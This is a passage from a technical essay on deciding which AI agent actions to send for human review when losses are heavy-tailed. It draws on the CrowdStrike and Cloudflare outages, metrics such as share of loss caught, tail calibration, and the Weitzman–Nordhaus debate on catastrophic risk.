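where β (beta) measures how strongly errors spread through unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best policy is all or nothing: review everything if h exceeds c, and nothing otherwise. With propagation, each additional unreviewed action also makes the others more dangerous, so the best policy can lie in between. When h is below c, the best share to leave unreviewed is

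a = (c − h)/(2βh),

or everything, if the formula gives more than 1. With β = 1.5, the operator should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if h is 0.3 times the cost of a review, but only 8% if it is 0.8 times.

In this model, leaving everything unreviewed is best only if h × (1 + 2β) is no more than c. If the firm's 85 cents at α = 1.1 is the harm before propagation, reviewing any of the low tier is worthwhile only if β exceeds about 2.4. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured β, and they present the formula as a conceptual model. It also assumes that review never misses a harm and that all actions are alike. The model's useful result is that an operator who measures the harm from a small number of unreviewed actions could underestimate the harm from leaving nearly all actions unreviewed.

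### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had treated updates of this kind as low-risk.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a sensor on each customer's machine. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. One changes the sensor's code, and the other, called Rapid Response Content, is configuration data that tells the existing code which new threats to look for. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2024, Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, explained how the company had released the configuration updates.

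| | Sensor code | Configuration updates before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Extensive automated and manual tests | An automated validator checked each update |
| Release | To CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone | To all customers in one session |
| Customer's control | Could stay one or two versions behind | No control over timing |
| Frequency | Less often | 10 to 12 a day |

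The fault had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new feature in the sensor defined 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch, partly because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to read the missing value. In March and April the company released four configuration updates for the feature, all with the same wildcard, and they worked as expected.

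On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more updates, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator checked that update as if the sensor would receive 21 values, and passed it. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike sent the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but machines that had already crashed needed repair. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

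Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that those companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion, of which insurers would cover 10% to 20%. About a quarter of the companies were disrupted, and Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts their average loss at $43.6 million. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, and its figure comes from a model. But the figure leaves out smaller companies, public services and knock-on effects, so the full loss was probably larger. If the figure is roughly right, the loss averaged at least $635 for each of the 8.5 million computers affected, so the total was large because a modest harm was repeated many times.

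There was little warning in the company's record. The written *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) describes the release as part of a "longstanding, routine process" and says that the company's checks had worked for a decade without such an incident. At 10 updates a day, a decade would include 36,500 updates, so one loss of $5.4 billion comes to roughly $148,000 per update. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it rests on a single event, the update rate may have been lower in earlier years, and we chose this company because it had the disaster. Even a tenth of it would pay for a lot of testing. But customers bore most of the loss, so CrowdStrike's own expected loss per update was smaller, and so was its incentive to test.

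Sending more updates through the same validator would not have helped, because it had checked this one and passed it, and its catch rate for this type of fault was effectively zero. A trial on a few real machines would probably have exposed the problem, because affected computers crashed soon after getting the update.

CrowdStrike has since added a test that the number of inputs matches, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and begun testing every configuration update inside the part of the sensor that reads it. It now releases updates to successively larger groups of machines, pausing to look for problems before each expansion, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Meyers told the House hearing that the company now treats configuration updates as code. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could also lock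 their machines to a particular version, and the sensor could detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode. The gradual release lowers the loss cap M, because a bad update now reaches fewer machines before someone stops it.

### A similar failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, had a similar outage on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare says it was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It needed to inspect larger web requests, so it used its gradual release system to increase a memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

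During the release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer. The tool had no effect on customer traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off. They made this second change through a global configuration system that did not release changes gradually. The network then failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The change that led to the outage had seemed harmless, and the engineers had taken less care over it than over the change to live traffic.

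Less than three weeks earlier, Cloudflare had a longer outage, of about two hours and ten minutes. It involved a data file, which the company also treated as configuration. After the second outage, Cloudflare started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", and in 2026 it announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually by default, monitors the network's health as they spread, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could already release configuration gradually, but Cloudflare says that this took each team significant effort and that they did not do it consistently.

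## Testing a risk score by the losses it misses

An operator that reviews only the highest-scoring actions relies on the risk score to rank the actions that cause large losses near the top. The standard tests of a score measure how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones, so a lost scratch file and a lost production database each count as one harm.

### What the standard measures leave out

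Five measures are common:

- Accuracy is the share of all actions that the score correctly classifies as harmful or harmless.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags.
- The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.
- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions with a predicted harm probability of 1% do harm.
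- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Lower is better.

None of them takes the size of the loss into account. Suppose the invented firm tests two scores on a separate set of 1,000,000 past actions. We assume that it knows every outcome, though harms from unreviewed actions often go unrecorded. Of these actions, 1,000 did harm: 990 cost $1,000 each and ten cost $5 million each, for a total of $50.99 million. The firm can review only 10,000 actions, so it flags those that rank highest on each score. With score A, it flags 900 of the small harms and none of the large ones. With score B, it flags 300 small harms and eight large ones.

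| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 90% | 31% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Share of the loss flagged | 1.8% | 79% |
| Net saving from the reviews | $670,000 | $32.2 million |

(The area under the curve assumes a random order within the flagged actions and within the rest. The saving uses the firm's usual $5 review and catch rate of 0.8.)

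Score A does better than Score B on all three standard measures, but Score B saves 48 times as much money. The ten large harms make up 1% of the harmful actions but cause 98% of the loss. Moving all ten from the top of a ranking to the bottom would lower the area under the curve by only 0.01. Accuracy is even less informative, since a score that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) reports the same reversal in a test on synthetic card payments. It compares a model that had no information about payment amounts with a cruder method that ranked payments from largest to smallest. The model scored 0.34 on average precision and the ranking by amount scored 0.14. Average precision summarises how near the top a ranking puts the frauds, and it counts each fraud equally. But when each method flagged its top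 1% of payments, the model caught 63% of the money lost to fraud and the ranking by amount caught 83%. A full model that used the amounts along with all the other information caught 99%.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy is the right measure for choosing a score only if a miss costs the same as a false alarm. For the firm, a false alarm costs about $5 and a miss at least $1,000. The researchers also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

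Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that when a model can pass uncertain cases to a person, ranking models by accuracy amounts to setting the relative penalty for errors to zero. An operator who relies on that ranking could pick a model that does more harm than good.

### How calibration can hide a tenfold error

Suppose a score gives every low-tier action a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. On average, the Brier score worsens by the square of the difference:

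(0.0001 − 0.00001)² = 0.0000000081,

or about 8 in a billion. Even a perfect forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.0001 here, so the error makes it worse by less than one part in 10,000. On a calibration plot with axes from 0 to 1, the point would lie almost exactly on the diagonal.

But the firm would understate the expected loss of a low-tier action tenfold. At α = 0.7, its estimate would be $2.08 instead of $20.80. This estimate is below the break-even point, so the firm would leave the whole tier unreviewed and give up savings of about $11.5 million a month.

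The firm can easily find the error by comparing the ratio of recorded to predicted harms instead of the difference. The score predicts about ten harms a month in the low tier, and the firm records 99, roughly ten times as many.

Another option is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The same tenfold error worsens it by about 14%. Flores and colleagues explain why the two measures differ so much. The Brier score is equivalent to the average cost of bad decisions over all probability thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Thresholds below 1% therefore get only 1% of the weight, but the firm's break-even probability is 0.31% even at the high tier's mean harm of $2,000. The log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

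Flores and colleagues also derive versions of both measures that average only over the thresholds an operator could plausibly use. They tested these on models that predict breast cancer, where guidelines for preventive treatment put the threshold between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but it scored best when only thresholds in that range counted. Restricting the range would help an operator whose harms are all about the same size, but the method still treats every missed case as equally harmful.

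A perfectly calibrated risk score can still miss the largest losses if it measures only the probability of harm. If deleting a scratch file and deleting a production database each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the score correctly gives both the same probability. It therefore ranks them as equally urgent, even though losing the database would do far more harm.

### Taleb's theorem on events and their costs

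Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that forecasting whether something will happen is a different task from forecasting how much will be gained or lost if it does. Taleb's example is a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast if a fall is unlikely but would be very large.

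To measure the difference, take a high cutoff K. A binary forecast gives the probability that a loss exceeds K. Multiplying that probability by K gives a rough expected loss from such events, but it values every one of them at the cutoff, when most are larger. For a power law with α above 1, Taleb shows that as K grows,

expected loss beyond K → α/(α − 1) × K × P(X > K).

Under an exact Pareto law, losses above any cutoff K follow the same law with K as the new minimum, so their average is always the same multiple of K, about 7.7 when α = 1.15. For thin-tailed losses, the multiple approaches 1 as K rises. With a standard normal distribution, it is about 1.4 when one outcome in ten exceeds K and about 1.06 when one in 10,000 does. When the multiple is close to 1, a good forecast of the probability that a loss exceeds K is nearly a forecast of the loss, because losses above K average only slightly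 more than K.

The theorem doesn't apply when α is 1 or less, but the firm's $1 billion cap makes the multiple finite in every case:

| Tail index α | Multiple without a cap | Multiple for harms above $1 million, with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | infinite | 24 |

Even if the firm knew exactly how often harms exceed $1 million, counting each as a $1 million loss would understate the expected loss from them by a factor of 6 at α = 1.1 and 24 at α = 0.7.

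Uncertainty about α increases the multiple further. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the average multiple without a cap is 7.7, compared with 6 at α = 1.2.

A forecaster can also make correct predictions and still go bankrupt. Taleb gives a simplified version of a real fund that collapsed in 2018. The fund earns 1 − x² on a day when the market moves by x, and its managers predict that the average daily move will be below 1. In one week, the market moves by 1 on five days and doesn't move on the other two. In another week, it moves by 5 on one day and doesn't move on the other six. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times, but the fund gains 2 in the first week and loses 18 in the second.

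### The case for binary scores

Taleb concludes that risk managers should never work with probabilities alone. Critics of this view defend binary forecasts mainly because people can check them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote *False Dichotomy Alert* in reply to a later paper in which Taleb and colleagues attacked "superforecasting", a programme that selects and trains people to forecast political events. The programme used yes-or-no questions that resolved soon, so forecasters quickly learned how they had done. Over more than 400 questions, it averaged Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

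Being better at telling real threats from other cases is valuable wherever the alarm threshold lies. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the real threats raise a false alarm in 31% of the other cases, while superforecasters who catch the same share raise one in 16%. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that nobody can guard against every imaginable catastrophe, so anyone who takes precautions has already judged some to be more probable than others.

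Tetlock and colleagues' evidence is much weaker for rare events. The tournament used questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody knows how quickly. If a firm's low-tier harms have a probability of 1 in 10,000, they are far outside the tested range.

Binary measures do have a statistical advantage, as Taleb's own mathematics confirms. The average of many independent yes-or-no outcomes converges at the usual fast rate, however heavy the tail of the underlying losses. With 99 low-tier harms in a month, the firm can estimate p to within about 20%, but at α = 0.7 even a year of data leaves the mean harm uncertain by a factor of ten.

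Since the expected loss is p × m, a tenfold error in p distorts it as much as a tenfold error in m. Log loss and comparisons of predicted and actual harm counts are sensible tests of the estimate of p because they give results quickly. But using them to choose the final ranking is safe only when harms are similar in size or the score satisfies the conditions for a single cutoff.

### The share of loss caught at a fixed budget

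The most direct replacement for recall is the share of the total loss that comes from the actions an operator has the capacity to review. To calculate it, the operator ranks past actions by score, takes as many from the top as it can review, adds up their losses, and divides by the total loss from all the actions. Score B gets 79% on this measure, and Score A gets 1.8%.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) describes a version called savings, which subtracts the cost of the reviews from the detected losses before dividing by total losses. When reviews are free, savings is the share of fraudulent money detected. Both versions assume that a review always stops the harm, so an operator should first multiply the detected losses by the catch rate of its reviews, which may be lower for large harms.

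Wu used the share of loss to compare ways of ranking real online payments. The test set had 118,108 payments, and the review budget covered the top-ranked 1%. Frauds outnumbered the available reviews by more than three to one, so it mattered a great deal which frauds were caught.

| How the payments were ranked | Average precision | Share of fraud losses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model's fraud score | 0.548 | 18.8% |
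| Score from a model trained with more weight on large frauds | 0.444 | 24.2% |
| Fraud score × square root of the amount | 0.457 | 33.5% |
| Fraud score × amount | 0.307 | 38.4% |

Multiplying the ordinary score by the amount doubled the share of losses caught, without retraining. It also made average precision much worse, so an operator using that metric would have rejected the change. Multiplying by the square root of the amount kept three-quarters of the gain in losses caught and ranked frauds much better than multiplying by the full amount did.

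Multiplying the score by the payment amount sends larger payments to review, but it also reduces the fraudulent share of the money in flagged payments from 89% to 33%. If blocking a large legitimate payment upsets a customer more than blocking a small one, some of the gain disappears. Wu's comparison doesn't include review costs or customer complaints.

### Separate models for probability and severity

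Unlike a bank, an operator of AI agents has to predict how severe a harm would be, using information such as which systems the action can reach and whether anyone could undo it. The operator can train one model to estimate p and another to estimate m, then rank actions by p × m.

If the review budget is fixed, the severity model only has to estimate the relative sizes of losses correctly. Estimates that are all ten times too low produce the same ranking, so the same actions get reviewed. This error matters, however, if the operator decides how many actions to review by comparing p × m with the break-even point.

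Severity models are harder to test than probability models. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that this is partly unavoidable. They show that even under a proper scoring rule, where a forecaster does best on average by reporting honest beliefs, two forecasts can have almost the same average score and completely different tails.

A mixture of two kinds of harm shows how this can happen. Harms that follow the firm's law at α = 3 have a mean of $1,500. Replacing one in a hundred with a harm from the law at α = 0.7 raises the mean to about $3,600, even though most of the replacements look ordinary. As the share of harms from the heavier law shrinks, the difference in the average score shrinks towards zero, but without a cap the mixture's tail index would stay at 0.7 however small that share became.

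*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the tail directly, because a forecast can be calibrated overall but wrong about extremes. One check is whether losses exceed a high threshold as often as the forecast predicts, and the other is whether the losses that exceed it are as large as predicted.

The firm could apply both checks to a year of low-tier harms. Suppose the true tail index α is 0.7, and the severity model correctly predicts 59 harms above $72,000 but assumes α = 1.5 beyond that point. The model passes the frequency check but fails the size check, because it predicts about two harms above $720,000 and the firm records about twelve. Both checks cover only the range of losses in the data, so the firm could not use them to determine whether the same power law holds at $100 million.

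### Tests on constructed severe cases

Real disasters are scarce, so an operator can write test cases, such as a command that deletes a live database, a script that sends customer records to an outsider, or a payment instruction with extra zeros. It then checks whether their risk scores are high enough to trigger review.

A score that flags everything does best on a test made up only of disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation that compares the best possible forecast with one that deliberately adds 2.5 to every prediction. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best possible forecast and 2.51 for the inflated one. Over the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the inflated forecast did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

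Operators should therefore mix the severe cases into a large number of ordinary actions and keep the review budget fixed, so that each false alarm uses up a review. The same principle applies to judging numerical forecasts. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules for forecasts that give a full distribution, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers an equivalent for forecasts that give a single number.

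The severe cases also need their own pass mark. Lonkar proves that any weighted average of several measures can rank one system above another that does better on the most important measure. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, which the system must meet whatever its average.

A score can pass such a test with no misses and still have a substantial miss rate. If it catches all n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten cases, that limit is 26%. It takes 59 cases to get the limit below 5%, and about 2,995 to get it down to 1 in 1,000. Fifty variations on the same incident, such as a deleted database, are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated incidents.

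Constructed cases cannot show how often severe harms occur or how large the resulting losses are. They also cover only the disasters someone thought of. CrowdStrike's tests before the 2024 outage, for example, left out the case that crashed the computers.

### When a few losses decide the result

Score B's 79% depends almost entirely on ten actions, of which it caught eight. The 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, so if large harms remain the same share of total loss, Score B could catch anywhere from 44% to 96% of the loss. For Score A, which caught none of the ten, the range is 2% to 32%. Ten cases are enough to prefer Score B, but too few to estimate precisely how much of the loss it catches.

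This calculation is generous, because all ten large harms cost the same. Suppose one of them had cost $500 million instead of $5 million. The share of loss that Score B catches would then depend on where that one action ranked:

| | Score B caught the $500 million harm | Score B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss caught | 98% | 7% |
| The same, leaving out the largest loss | 77% | 88% |

The score catches eight of ten large harms in both columns. An operator should therefore report the share of loss with and without the largest loss, along with the number of large harms included. If the two shares are far apart, the headline figure mostly reflects one action. The share without the largest loss is only a check on the headline figure, because it leaves out most of the money at stake.

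An interval for a measure like this usually comes from the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data. Wu resampled whole days because payments on the same day are related, and an operator could similarly resample whole sessions or faults. But no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest on record, so with a very heavy tail the interval will usually be too narrow.

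Waiting for more large losses is realistic only when the tail is very heavy. At α = 0.7, the firm's low tier produces about nine harms a year above $1 million, enough for a rough comparison of two scores. At α = 1.1, it produces one every 20 months, so a test that needs ten would take almost 17 years.

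## Choosing a threshold when the average loss cannot be pinned down

At α = 0.7, the case for reviewing the invented firm's low tier depends on the loss cap M, the largest loss that one action can cause. Nobody has observed that loss, and plausible guesses lead to opposite decisions:

| Loss cap, M | Mean harm, m | Loss that one $5 review prevents | Review the low tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | $4.04 | No |
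| $100 million | $103,000 | $8.25 | Yes |
| $1 billion | $208,000 | $16.64 | Yes |
| $10 billion | $417,000 | $33.39 | Yes |

Review pays only if the cap is above about $20 million. The firm can check this more easily than it can estimate the mean, by listing what its agents have access to and asking whether any single action could cost more than that. However, the break-even cap is sensitive to the tail index, and at α = 0.8 it is about $416 million.

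### Expected loss under a stated cap

The firm can keep the break-even rule, choose a cap, and state both that cap and the one at which the decision would change. If the tail index α is also uncertain, the firm can average the mean harm over the plausible values. Suppose the cap is $1 billion and α is either 0.7, which gives a mean harm of $208,000, or 1.1, which gives $8,488. Reviewing the tier is then worthwhile only if the manager thinks the chance of the heavier tail (α = 0.7) is above about 27%.

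This is the simplest rule, and it makes the disputed guesses visible. But it treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million as equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, which is reasonable only for an operator that could survive the larger loss.

### Risk aversion and expected utility

Expected utility replaces each amount of money with the value the owner places on having it. For a risk-averse owner, each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. A common utility function is the logarithm of wealth, under which halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good.

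Suppose the firm is worth $2 billion and the cap is $1 billion. A loss at the cap then counts as about $1.39 billion, while small losses count at close to face value. When each action is considered on its own, a review at α = 0.7 is worth $19.45 instead of $16.64. The adjustment is modest because most harms, even large ones, are small compared with $2 billion.

If the firm is worth $1 billion or less, a harm at the cap would leave it with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Since reviewers miss a fifth of harms, expected utility is minus infinity with or without review, so the rule cannot be used to choose between them.

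Risk aversion doesn't always favour more review, either. *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* derives the best cutoff for a score that informs a choice between two actions, and shows that the risk-averse cutoff can be above or below the risk-neutral one. For example, suppose someone with $100 has a 90% chance of losing $90, and a $9 review would reduce that chance to 72%. The review prevents $16.20 of loss on average, so a risk-neutral person would buy it. But it also leaves a 72% chance of ending up with $1, so someone with logarithmic utility would decline it and accept a 90% chance of ending up with $10. A large firm paying $5 a review can ignore this effect.

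### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst one in a million actions. Banks and insurers use it because an ordinary average can hide rare, very large losses. The last row of the table below shows a simpler measure, the loss that only one action in a million exceeds.

| Low tier at α = 0.7 | Cap of $10 million | Cap of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
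| Average loss per unreviewed action | $5.05 | $20.80 |
| Expected shortfall, no review | $3.6 million | $19.4 million |
| Expected shortfall, every action reviewed | $0.9 million | $4.0 million |
| Loss that one unreviewed action in a million exceeds | $720,000 | $720,000 |

Review cuts the expected shortfall by at least three-quarters under either cap, so a firm that wants to limit its worst losses has a strong reason to review. But the expected shortfall is even more sensitive to the cap than the mean is. Raising the cap from $10 million to $1 billion multiplies the mean by 4.1 and the expected shortfall by 5.4. Without a cap, both are infinite when α is 1 or less. Chen and Wang point out that the measure in the last row stays finite even then. This is because it ignores how much larger losses can get beyond the point it marks.

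### A limit on the chance of ruin

A firm that can't estimate its average loss may still know what size of loss would destroy it. It can set a limit on the yearly probability of such a loss and review enough actions to stay within the limit.

Suppose a harm above $100 million would ruin the firm. At α = 0.7, one low-tier harm in 3,162 is that large, so the low tier produces one about every 32 months. If such harms are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 31%. Reviewing the whole tier reduces that chance to about 7%.

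If the firm's limit is 10% a year, it must stop about 72% of ruinous harms. Its reviewers catch 80% of the harms in the actions they review, and the firm cannot tell which actions are the most dangerous, so it has to review 90% of the tier, which costs $4.5 million a month. The firm cannot meet a limit of 1%, because it would have to stop 97% of ruinous harms, and reviewing every action would stop only 80%.

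This rule has the advantage of not depending on the cap, as long as the cap is above $100 million, but it still depends on the tail index. With a year of data, the 95% interval for α ran from 0.52 to 0.88, and over that range the yearly chance of ruin without review falls from about 75% to 10%. The rule also treats a loss of $101 million and one of $1 billion as equally bad. That suits the firm's owners, who lose everything in both cases, but not the people who suffer the harm.

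### The best worst case

An operator unwilling to put probabilities on the tail index can choose a range for it and prepare for the worst value. Published indices for similar losses run from roughly 0.6 to 1.2. With losses capped at $1 billion, the worst case is α = 0.6, where an unreviewed action has an expected cost of about $63 and a reviewed one about $18, including the cost of the review. Under this rule, the operator would therefore review the whole tier.

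A gentler version compares regrets, or how much more each choice could cost than the best choice for the true index α. If the firm skips review and α is 0.6, it gives up $44.7 million a month. If it reviews everything and α is 1.2, it wastes $4.5 million a month. Reviewing everything has the smaller maximum regret, largely because a needless review wastes at most $5.

In both versions, whoever sets the range can determine the result. If the range started at 0.85 instead of 0.6, both would lead to no review. They also give the extreme value full weight even if it is far less likely than the others. Most operators would make better use of what little they know by averaging over several values of α and checking a ruin limit separately.

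### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that dependence on an arbitrary cap is a general problem for cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society deciding how much consumption to give up now to have one more certain unit of it in the future. The argument has three steps:

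1. The society doesn't know how widely future growth could vary, and has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. If it knew the spread, growth might follow a normal distribution, whose extremes are vanishingly rare. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail.
2. Because growth compounds, a collapse twice as deep in terms of growth leaves the society far less than half as much to consume. The value of one more unit of consumption therefore rises exponentially with the depth of the collapse, while the probability of the collapse falls only as a power law.
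3. The exponential wins, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

Weitzman then sets a minimum level of consumption to make the answer finite. This minimum depends on how much the society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. Under the *dismal theorem*, as this value grows without limit, so does the amount the society should give up now.

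Weitzman is concerned less with the infinite average loss than with the effect of removing it. Any cutoff makes the average finite, but the result can be very large and can depend heavily on a number that nobody understands well. At α = 0.7, the firm's average loss depends in this way on its loss cap.

Weitzman allows one exception, when there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. Losses have a natural limit when the uncertainty affects only a small part of a person's or society's assets. The exception covers an agent that can reach only one company's test files, but it applies much less well to an agent that can change software on millions of other people's machines.

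### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem's conditions don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) identifies two conditions the theorem requires. The harm from lost consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption must be likely enough.

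A simplified version shows how the two interact. Let η (eta) measure risk aversion, and let the probability density of consumption near zero be proportional to consumption raised to the power k, so that a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite only if

η < k + 2.

It is finite when k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and η = 3.5, so a fat tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite.

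Nordhaus also thinks that the first condition leads to absurd choices. A society with Weitzman's kind of utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. On the second condition, he examined past collapses in consumption in two databases and found that their tail didn't appear fat enough for the theorem to apply.

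In the reply, Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policy choice, and the best decision can stop changing even when the expected loss keeps growing. He suggests testing for this by including rarer and rarer events and seeing whether the best policy keeps changing. For the firm at α = 0.7, the mean harm roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in the cap, without limit. But the choice between reviewing the tier and leaving it alone changes only once, at $20 million, and stays the same at any higher cap. The tail still affects how much to spend on each review at every level, because the loss that a review prevents keeps growing as the cap rises.

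Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his argument than to its technical form. Nordhaus's reply does little to weaken Weitzman's narrower point that a cutoff doesn't make a fat-tailed analysis reliable.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates a wider objection. If an operator multiplies probability by severity, someone can always justify more review by imagining a worse disaster. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the view that accepts this reasoning *fanaticism*. On that view, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

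Capping the loss partly solves this problem. With a cap of $1 billion and a catch rate of 0.8, a $5 review can't be worthwhile if the harm probability is below 1 in 160 million, however bad the imagined harm. Someone who wants to review such actions anyway has to defend a higher cap or a higher probability.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. An operator that does this should apply the cutoff to the whole tier over a year or more, not to one action at a time. At α = 0.7, the chance that a given low-tier action causes a harm above $720,000 is one in a million. If the firm ignored chances that small, it would ignore 93% of its expected loss, even though the low tier contains 990,000 actions and so produces a harm of that size about once a month.

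Neither answer works if the chance of harm is tiny even for the whole tier and the harm has no obvious limit. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny enough chance of something enormously better. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

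A firm's owners can lose only as much money as they have, so their losses are capped and they can largely avoid the paradox. An operator whose agents could harm very large numbers of people can't avoid it so easily, because capping those harms means treating all harms above some size as equal, which is a moral judgement.

### Why pooling may not help

Firms can't protect themselves against a single huge loss by pooling uncapped losses with a tail index of 1 or less. As we saw, averaging such losses makes large amounts more likely. If a hundred firms pooled theirs, each would be more likely to face a large bill, whereas sharing risk normally makes each firm's bill steadier.

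The proof, which also covers unequal shares, is in Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. Let X₁ to Xₙ be losses that follow the same Pareto law with α ≤ 1, and let w₁ to wₙ be one firm's shares in them, which add up to 1. If the firm has a share in at least two of the losses, then

P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every x above the smallest possible loss. The losses must be independent, or related in such a way that a small loss for one firm makes small losses for the others less likely. The result extends to losses that occur only after some rare event, whether the firms share that event or each has its own.

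A firm that pools its losses with nine similar firms pays towards ten times as many losses, but only a tenth of each. For the firm's share to exceed a given large amount, a loss must be ten times as large as it would without the pool, and so 10^α times as rare. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a large bill by about 10^(1−α), which reduces it by about two-thirds at α = 1.5 and doubles it at α = 0.7.

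Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*. They show that the more evenly a firm spreads its exposure over such losses, the more likely a large total loss becomes. Vincent (2026) proves in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* that equal sharing has the same effect under a version of the Pareto law in which losses come only in whole units.

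If the mean loss is finite, pooling cannot raise the chance of exceeding every amount, because that would raise a firm's average bill, which is the same with or without the pool. A cap on losses makes the mean finite, so pooling must then reduce the chance of some large bills. The paper on risk exchange by Chen and colleagues shows that pooling is still certain to raise the chance of exceeding any amount up to the cap multiplied by the firm's smallest share.

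Suppose ten firms each suffer one harm at α = 0.7, with a $1 billion cap. If they share the losses equally, the penalty is certain up to $100 million.

| One firm's bill | Each firm bears its own harm | Ten firms share equally |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 million | 1 in 1,950 | about 1 in 970 |
| More than $110 million | 1 in 3,380 | about 1 in 550,000 |

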